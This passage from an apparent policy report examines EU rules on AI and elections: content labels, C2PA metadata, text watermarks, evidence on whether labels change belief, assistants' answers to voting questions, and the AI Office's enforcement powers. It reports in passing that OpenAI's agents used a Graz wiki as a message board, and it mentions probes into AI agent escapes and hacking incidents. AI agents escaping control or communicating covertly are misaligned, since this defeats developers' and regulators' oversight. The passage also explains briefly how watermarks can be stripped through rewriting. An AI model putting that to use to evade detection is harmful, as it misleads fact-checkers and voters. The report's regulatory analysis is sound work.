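A separate voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (here the Transparency Code), sets out how to comply. The first list had more than 180 signatories. By 18 November there were 266, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The image company Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, xAI, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. The law still applies to them, and they have to show that their own methods are adequate.

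Three gaps in these rules matter for elections. The duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so someone who posts a fake clip of a politician from a private account may not have to label it. A chatbot's reply that only one user sees doesn't count as published text, so the labelling rules hardly affect a slanted assistant. The articles that Iranian operators placed in real news outlets under invented names might have escaped a label, because an editor at the outlet could have reviewed them.

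### How the marks work

Visible labels are the simplest kind of mark. The Commission offers free icons, and companies that design their own must include the letters "AI". Under the Transparency Code, labels go near the headline of a text, or at the start of a video and at regular intervals after that, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

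Signed metadata is a statement about a file's origin that travels inside the file. It works as follows:

1. The AI system writes a short statement, for example that it generated the picture.
2. It calculates a number from the file's contents, which would change if anyone altered the picture.
3. It signs the statement and the number with a secret key.
4. Checking software confirms the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the number.

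Most companies use a shared standard called C2PA, which IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers the only technology that meets the Transparency Code's criteria. A C2PA statement of a file's origin is hard to forge but easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and some platforms remove it when people share a picture. Camera makers also use C2PA, so photographers can show where a genuine picture came from. That could help counter false claims such as the one that AI had generated the crowd in the photograph of Kamala Harris's arrival in Detroit.

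Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata, so developers hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally well be "grey" or "overcast", and a model normally settles such choices at random. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which replaces that randomness with a secret key. In simplified form:

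1. The model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities.
2. The key, combined with the few words before, assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1.
3. The model writes a candidate with a 1 if there is one.
4. A detector that has the key recalculates the digits and counts the 1s.

The digits change with the preceding words, so the model doesn't favour "grey" over "overcast" in general. In a text written by a human, about half the words would get a 1. If the two candidates differ for 40% of the words in a model's text, three-quarters of those words and half of the others get a 1, which is 60% overall.

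In a text of 50 words, that means 30 ones instead of 25, and about one human text in ten would have as many by chance. In 200 words, it means 120 instead of 100, which would happen in about one human text in 350. In 1,000 words, it would happen in fewer than one human text in a billion. Real systems need less text because they repeat the contest several times for each word, but length still matters. The Transparency Code exempts texts under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which covers most comments on social media. Factual passages also give weaker results, because the model has fewer words to choose from.

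Images have more room than text for a hidden watermark. A watermark in the pixels can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026).

| Mark | Reposting | Screenshot | Deliberate editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label inside a picture | Survives | Survives | Anyone can crop or cover it |
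| Signed metadata | Survives if the platform keeps it | Lost | Easy to remove |
| Watermark in a picture | Survives | Usually survives | A determined attacker may remove it |
| Watermark in text | Survives | Survives, since the words are the same | Lost after thorough rewriting or translation |

These marks don't help when a developer doesn't use them. A text watermark is added by changing how the model picks each word, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave that change out. They can also use the model to rewrite marked text and erase the pattern. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote the text.

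A watermark doesn't prove that the ideas in a text came from an AI, either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI watermark if they use Claude to tidy or translate them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirms that translations carry it. This matters in a Union with 24 official languages. If a Latvian candidate wrote a speech in Latvian and published Claude's English translation, an opponent could present the watermark as proof that the speech isn't the candidate's own.

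### Marks that nobody reads

Readers can't see metadata or watermarks, so on social media the platform has to check for them and display the result. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge makes this point in a Politico article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). But the Transparency Code only encourages platforms to preserve labels (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

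Platforms have mostly left labelling to their users. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all ask users to declare realistic AI-made material. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn had also adopted C2PA.

Some fakes go unlabelled because of failures at each step between the AI system and the reader. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 60% of AI-made fakes come from systems that mark them, 70% of those marks survive, platforms check 60% of the surviving marks, and they display a label for 80% of the marks they find. Readers would then see a label on only about 20% of the fakes. If every AI system marked its output and nothing else improved, the share would rise to about 34%.

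Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermarks, so a fact-checker with a suspicious text would have to try the detectors one after another. Signatories must fix this by 2 February 2027, for example by setting up a shared service that sends each query to the right detector, or by putting a readable signpost to that detector in the content.

Watermarks may help investigators more than ordinary readers. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic so far offers text detection only to selected organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Anthropic watermarks short texts as well as long ones, so an investigator could combine a hundred comments from one suspicious account and test them together, even if each comment is too short to test alone. A positive result would suggest that Claude had helped write them, but it wouldn't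 identify the user, because the watermark contains no information about who requested the text.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels slightly affect whether people think something is accurate or really happened, but they seem to have almost no effect on whether people agree with an argument.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it was not measurably different.

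In *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message on a subject such as paying college athletes. Hedrih's *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (2026) reports that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points. Whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody made no significant difference, although most participants believed the label. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports that the labels also didn't change accuracy ratings or willingness to share. However, the labels described the author as an "expert" AI model, which may have made the text sound more authoritative than a bare "AI-generated" label would.

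The two results fit together reasonably well. A photograph of a riot is evidence only if the riot took place, so it matters a great deal whether a machine made it, while an argument about student athletes can be good whoever wrote it. Information about motive might help readers more, since the short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut a model's persuasive effect by almost half. EU law has required paid political advertisements to name their sponsor since October 2025, but a covert campaign will hide its sponsor too.

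Labels can also raise trust in unlabelled material. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people from the EU and the United States 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. With labels, participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims that had AI-made pictures, compared with 82.1% without labels. But participants who saw labels also believed more of the false claims that had human-made pictures, and fewer of the true claims that had labelled AI-made ones. On a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where zero means guessing, the groups with labels scored 0.41 and the group without them scored 0.47. People relied on the labels even in a group where a third of the posts had the wrong label.

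This side effect is worrying because a campaign can always use a real photograph with a false caption. For example, it could present an old picture of a queue outside a polling station as today's, and the picture would get no label because it wasn't made with AI.

A German experiment estimated the size of both effects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI-made or altered pictures, and labelled half of those. Labels reduced belief that the pictured event was real by 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in the pictures without labels rose by about a fifth as much. If both effects stay the same size whatever the share of fakes labelled, labelling reduces average belief in fakes only when more than one in six carries a label. The invented example above, at 20%, is just over that threshold.

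The average may also overstate the benefit of labels. Honest users with harmless material are the most likely to label their pictures, so the unlabelled fakes that gain trust are probably more harmful than the labelled ones that lose it.

Experiments on AI labels for text have produced differing results. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"* reports two earlier experiments at the University of Zurich in which labels made people less willing to believe or share headlines, even true ones written by a human. The press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a study of science posts in which labels lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones. The increase for false posts is unusual enough that it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. The more consistent finding is that people treat labels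 as a hint about truth, although labels were never meant for that purpose.

### What developers can change in their assistants

A developer can change how its own assistant answers without anyone's help. The clearest case is questions about voting procedure, which have correct answers that an official body publishes. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI counted about a million ChatGPT replies that referred people to CanIVote.org, a site from state election officials. That figure measures how often the link appeared, but not how many people followed it or avoided a mistake.

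A link below a wrong answer would help only partly. About four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through to sources. If the same share checked the official page, 300 of the 500 people in the earlier example would still lose their vote to a wrong closing time. It would be better for the assistant to quote the closing time directly from the official page, or to give only the link if it can't find the time there. This should also largely prevent errors like the invented identification rules in the Scottish test.

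Assistants can also decline to recommend a party, as three of the five in the Spanish test did. But a developer has to check the whole reply, because the assistants in the Hungarian test often began by declining and then ranked the parties anyway. A bare refusal may send people to a less careful assistant, so it would be more helpful to direct them to an established voting aid, which publishes its statements and the parties' own answers.

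Training for even-handed answers aims to remove slant while keeping models helpful. Developers reward replies that treat opposing views with equal care and check the result, for example with paired prompts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on some 500 questions that the company had written itself. Westwood and colleagues found that even a short instruction to be neutral made models' answers seem less slanted to users.

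These tests use American politics, and they mostly measure tone. The Dutch and Hungarian failures were different because the assistants didn't match people with the party that shared their views. Training a model to write balanced essays won't teach it the positions of a new party that rarely appears in its training data. The model needs the party's current programme, which a developer can supply through web search at election time.

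Citing reliable publishers would make it harder for a planted page to reach users, especially on subjects that few outlets cover. But the evidence that good citations make answers accurate is weak, since the assistant with the fewest errors in the Scottish test linked to poor sources. Somebody also has to decide which publishers are reliable, and a fixed list would probably include every national broadcaster but leave out a two-person website that is the only outlet reporting on a town council.

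### When every assistant follows the same rule

If all the large assistants adopted the same list of publishers, whoever wrote the list would gain more influence over public debate than any single developer has now. A government could press for the removal of a critical newspaper, and the paper would disappear from every assistant at once. Even if the list were compiled in good faith, its mistakes would affect the users of every assistant.

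Shared rules also make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose two assistants are each wrong about 5% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about the same question only 0.25% of the time, so when one is wrong, a user who asks both will usually see that the answers differ. If their errors come from the same page, both are wrong together 5% of the time, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

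This objection is much stronger for opinions than for procedures. A polling station has one correct closing time, and users gain nothing from assistants that disagree about it. A common source still creates a single target, because an intruder who changed the date on an electoral commission's website would change it in every assistant. Developers can reduce that danger by keeping an earlier copy and asking the authority about any sudden change. There is no official answer to which party has the better housing policy, so a common rule should at most require developers to publish how they test for slant.

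### Platforms, newsrooms and a choice of assistants

Platforms decide which posts people see, regardless of who wrote them or which model they used. The DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. Platforms can also stop recommending posts from coordinated accounts, which would have mattered more in Romania than labelling pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues review research that found that warnings on false posts reduce belief in them, though one of the studies found that such measures also made people more suspicious of accurate information.

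The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is mostly a plan for coordination and funding. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which member states join voluntarily, a network of fact-checkers to cover all official languages, and more support for independent and local journalism. The centre could help national authorities understand campaigns that cross borders, since each authority otherwise sees only its own part. It is too new to know whether it changes what voters believe. A government that benefits from a campaign also has little reason to share warnings about it.

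The evidence for local journalism is better, although it comes from the United States and predates chatbots. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido report that after *The Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007, fewer people ran for local office and turnout fell in the suburbs that had relied on it most. Local reporting also gives AI assistants accurate sources. A planted page about a Slovenian mayor is much less likely to influence their answers if a newspaper has already covered the story. Public money can make a newspaper dependent on the government it reports on, so the method of funding matters as much as the amount.

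Having different assistants to choose from limits the damage any one can do. Opposite slants may roughly cancel out in an election result, but each user still gets a slanted picture, and people might choose the assistant that agrees with them. Choice helps most when people compare answers, but few have reason to do this when a question seems settled.

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

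| Measure | Evidence of effect | Share of the market covered | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | Moderate for fake pictures, with side effects; weak for arguments | Businesses and public bodies, but not private accounts | Publishers and platforms |
| Signed metadata | Strong as proof of origin while it lasts; little effect on readers unless someone displays it | Most large developers, some cameras | Developers and platforms |
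| Watermarks | Strong for long, unedited text; weak after rewriting | Most large closed models; users of downloaded models can avoid them | Developers and platforms |
| Voting information from official sources | Plausible, but no published trial | Each assistant that adopts it | Developers and electoral authorities |
| Declining to recommend a party | Moderate: it works technically, but the effect on voters is unknown | Three of five assistants in the Spanish test | Developers |
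| Training for even-handed answers | Moderate on American questions, weak for many parties | Several large developers | Developers |
| Citing reliable publishers | Weak | Assistants that search the web | Developers and publishers |
| Platform warnings and changes to recommendations | Moderate for warnings, less certain for recommendations | Very large platforms and search engines | Platforms |
| European Democracy Shield | None yet | The whole Union, in principle | Member states |
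| Support for local journalism | Moderate, from outside Europe | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Public funders and publishers |
| A choice of different assistants | Weak | The whole market, though many people use only one | Users and competing developers |

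## Who checks the developer's assessment, and what can they do?

The European Commission checks the developer's assessment through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. By early December, it had publicly used only the power to demand information. From January 2027, ChatGPT also comes under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers effects on elections whether or not those effects are specific to advanced models.

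### What the developer must hand over

A developer that signed the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The report describes the model and its expected use, gives the results of the risk analysis, lists the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the Office can judge the results for itself. Five samples may expose a badly designed test, but they can easily miss an occasional error. If an assistant gives the wrong closing time for polling stations in 5% of its answers, there is a 77% chance that all five samples will be correct.

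The full report may arrive up to 15 working days late if the developer first sends an interim version with its main reasons. A model released three weeks before an election could therefore be in use for the rest of the campaign before the Office sees the full report.

Independent evaluators must also test the model for each risk on the developer's list, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The search could easily fail for manipulation, since few organisations can run persuasion experiments on thousands of people in several languages. After release, the developer gives a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, but sets the criteria for choosing them.

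When something goes wrong, the Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

If an assistant misinformed thousands of voters and this counted as a breach of fundamental rights, the developer would have 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Voting in a European Parliament election lasts four days, so the report could arrive after voting had ended.

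An early incident report concerned OpenAI's agents, which had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September and that the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received a report. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its reporting deadline.

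### What the AI Office can do

The Act gives the Office four powers, which it can use in roughly this order. The right-hand column applies them to an assistant that seems to favour one party, assuming the slant qualifies as a systemic risk.

| Power | Article | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Ask for the developer's tests of party recommendations in each language |
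| Evaluate the model | 92 | Repeat the tests, or appoint experts to do so |
| Require measures | 93 | Order a correction or, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine the developer | 101 | Penalise a breach of its duties, or a false answer to the request |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for developers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for these breaches.

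A developer can avoid a formal order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the rules for testing a model. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could see which questions the testers asked and correct only those answers.

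When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the past 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. Barring everyone with such a contract would better protect the experts' independence, but it might exclude most people who know how to test these models.

Ordinary proceedings are too slow for a problem that appears late in an election campaign. The Commission needs time to reach preliminary findings, and the developer then has at least 21 days to answer them. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the rules. The regulation mentions damage to health, safety and other public interests that the AI Act covers. It doesn't name elections,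 but they plausibly belong to the last group.

People outside the Office can alert it to problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its developer has neglected its duties. But the complaint tool for the general public doesn't cover those duties, so a voter who notices a slanted answer can't use it to complain that the developer failed to assess the risk.

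### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post written that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, and quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

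Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. The safety requests covered how developers secure their models and monitor them after release, and whether outsiders evaluate the models. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen said they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

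The Commission's public descriptions don't indicate that the requests included specific questions about elections or manipulation. The questions about monitoring could cover both, but the Commission seems to have set its priorities in response to the summer's hacking incidents.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about those incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found the documents insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

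On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case could depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that legal experts doubt the Act covers the two companies' incidents, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports them, because it includes risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption would also be hard to invoke for a model already on sale, and one of the two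 OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Is the AI Office large enough?

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press (Soares). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave Parliament a figure of more than 40 for the safety unit. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover at most 15 companies. If the 72 people in the two teams did nothing else, there would be about five for each company. But the Office also supervises developers of less advanced models and AI systems built into very large platforms.

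The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can partly make up for the shortage. Its alerts can lead the Office to evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators without a new selection procedure. ENISA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. But the agency specialises in security, so its tests will probably show little about how well a model persuades voters.

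In a July letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A developer may well be more open about a weakness in a private meeting than in a reply that could lead to a fine. But private meetings leave no public record, so outsiders can't check whether the developer fixed the weakness.

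Political pressure may also make the Commission cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. But by September the Commission was speaking more sharply. Regnier said it was time for developers "to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

### A second law for ChatGPT

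On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users, or roughly one for every three people in the Union.

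OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess the risks of its service (Article 34), reduce them (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit every year.

| | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | A model, before release and while it is on the market | A service, including its design and algorithms, every year and before major changes |
| Which harms | Four compulsory risks under the Code, plus others that the developer considers systemic | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; health, minors and well-being |
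| Who checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | An independent auditor and the Commission |
| What researchers can use | Free access to the model for selected evaluators | Internal data for approved researchers; public data for a wider group |
| What the public can read | A summary of the Model Report, if necessary for managing the risk | Risk and audit reports, with confidential parts removed |
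| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover |

For public debate, the row on harms matters most. Under the AI Act, a developer can leave an unintended political slant off its list by arguing that older models are just as slanted. The DSA has no such test, so OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT's search function affects elections even if a much weaker model would cause the same harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it must also examine how the choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers, because the DSA expressly mentions media pluralism.

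An evaluator under the Code tests what a model can do, while a DSA auditor judges whether the company met its legal duties. An auditor could approve a sensible procedure for assessing election risks even if it missed an error about one country's polling stations.

Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to get data. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether the company's safeguards work. AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers from news sites. A larger group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can collect publicly accessible data. This gives them a lot to study on a social network but very little on ChatGPT, where each user sees a separate answer. Researchers will need internal data to find out how many Latvians ask ChatGPT about an election and how often its answers are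 wrong.

### Where the two laws meet

To avoid duplicate work, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a service's DSA assessment also covers the model inside it, except for significant systemic risks outside the DSA. Hacking is the clearest example of such a risk, because a DSA assessment of search results would be unlikely to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

The presumption would also leave gaps in the assessment of election risks. If thirty news apps used ChatGPT's underlying model through an API, OpenAI's DSA report on ChatGPT's answers about voting wouldn't cover those apps' readers. The timing also differs, because the Code requires an assessment before a model's release, whereas the main DSA assessment is annual.

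Hacker and colleagues propose a joint assessment of model and service. The platform would have to consider the model's errors, the developer would have to consider how the platform spreads them, and both would look for harms that arise only from the combination. Hacker and colleagues criticise the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus because it left advance investigations of such combined systems entirely to the Commission's DSA team.

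It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation rests on the search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine regard the status of the chat function as open. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. However, Article 34 also covers systems related to the service, and the chat function could be one. ChatGPT may search the web when asked when polling stations close, but answer without searching when asked which party has the best housing policy. If the chat function isn't covered, OpenAI could leave out of its assessment many of the conversations in which political slant matters most.

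The Commission's investigation of Grok on the social network X shows how the DSA can apply to an AI model through a platform. xAI developed the model, and X made it available to its users. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the network, the Commission began to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The Commission could not yet fine model developers under the AI Act, so the DSA was the obvious choice. In August, Help Net Security reported that the investigation had been opened but mentioned no decision. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so authorities have another way to act in similar cases.

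### What platforms' own risk reports have achieved

The first very large platforms have had to assess their own risks since August 2023, so their record is the best available guide to how well self-assessment works when outsiders check it.

The Commission has sometimes used the reports as a starting point for investigations. In March 2024 it opened an investigation of the shopping platform AliExpress after studying the company's risk report, transparency report and answers to formal questions, according to Pinsent Masons. Fifteen months later the Commission made a series of AliExpress's commitments binding and preliminarily found that the company had underestimated the risk from illegal products.

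Another shopping platform, Temu, shows why a regulator needs its own evidence. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Temu's risk assessment had relied on general industry information rather than details of its own marketplace. Test purchases had shown that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products. The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots in a similar way by asking them for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. Neither check needed access to the companies' internal systems or their accounts of their own risks.

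The record is less encouraging for elections. TikTok had been required to assess election risks for more than a year when Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote in December 2024. Eleven days after the ruling, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled those risks. The duty to write an assessment didn't prevent the crisis, though this doesn't prove that TikTok's assessment was poor.

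Companies can also delay their answers. In March 2024 the Commission asked Microsoft's search engine Bing about the risks of its generative AI functions. The Commission received no response and in May issued a binding demand with a deadline of 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*. The deadline was ten days before the European Parliament election began.

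Fines took much longer. Christoph notes that none of the early DSA proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but thinks the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The first fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, came two years after the Commission opened the case. X was fined for misleading verification marks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers, not for the quality of its risk assessment.

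Civil-society groups that studied the first published reports complained that platforms wrote more about users' harmful posts than about the design of their own services, and offered little evidence that their safeguards worked. Some scholars reviewed by Hacker and colleagues call risk-assessment duties "risk theatre", because they can create an impression of control while leaving the risks uncertain. Others point out that experts from different fields can assess the same risk by legitimate but incompatible methods, and that regulators have no agreed way to choose between them. The conflicting measures of political slant are an example.

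The reports also reach the public late. Platforms completed their first assessments in August 2023, but most people could not read them until November 2024, after the audits. If ChatGPT's first report takes the same 15 months, it will appear around April 2028, a year after France's next presidential election, though the Commission will see it much earlier. The public may never see the full Model Report for the model behind ChatGPT, so journalists and researchers who want to check OpenAI's claims about elections will have to rely mainly on the DSA report and their own tests.
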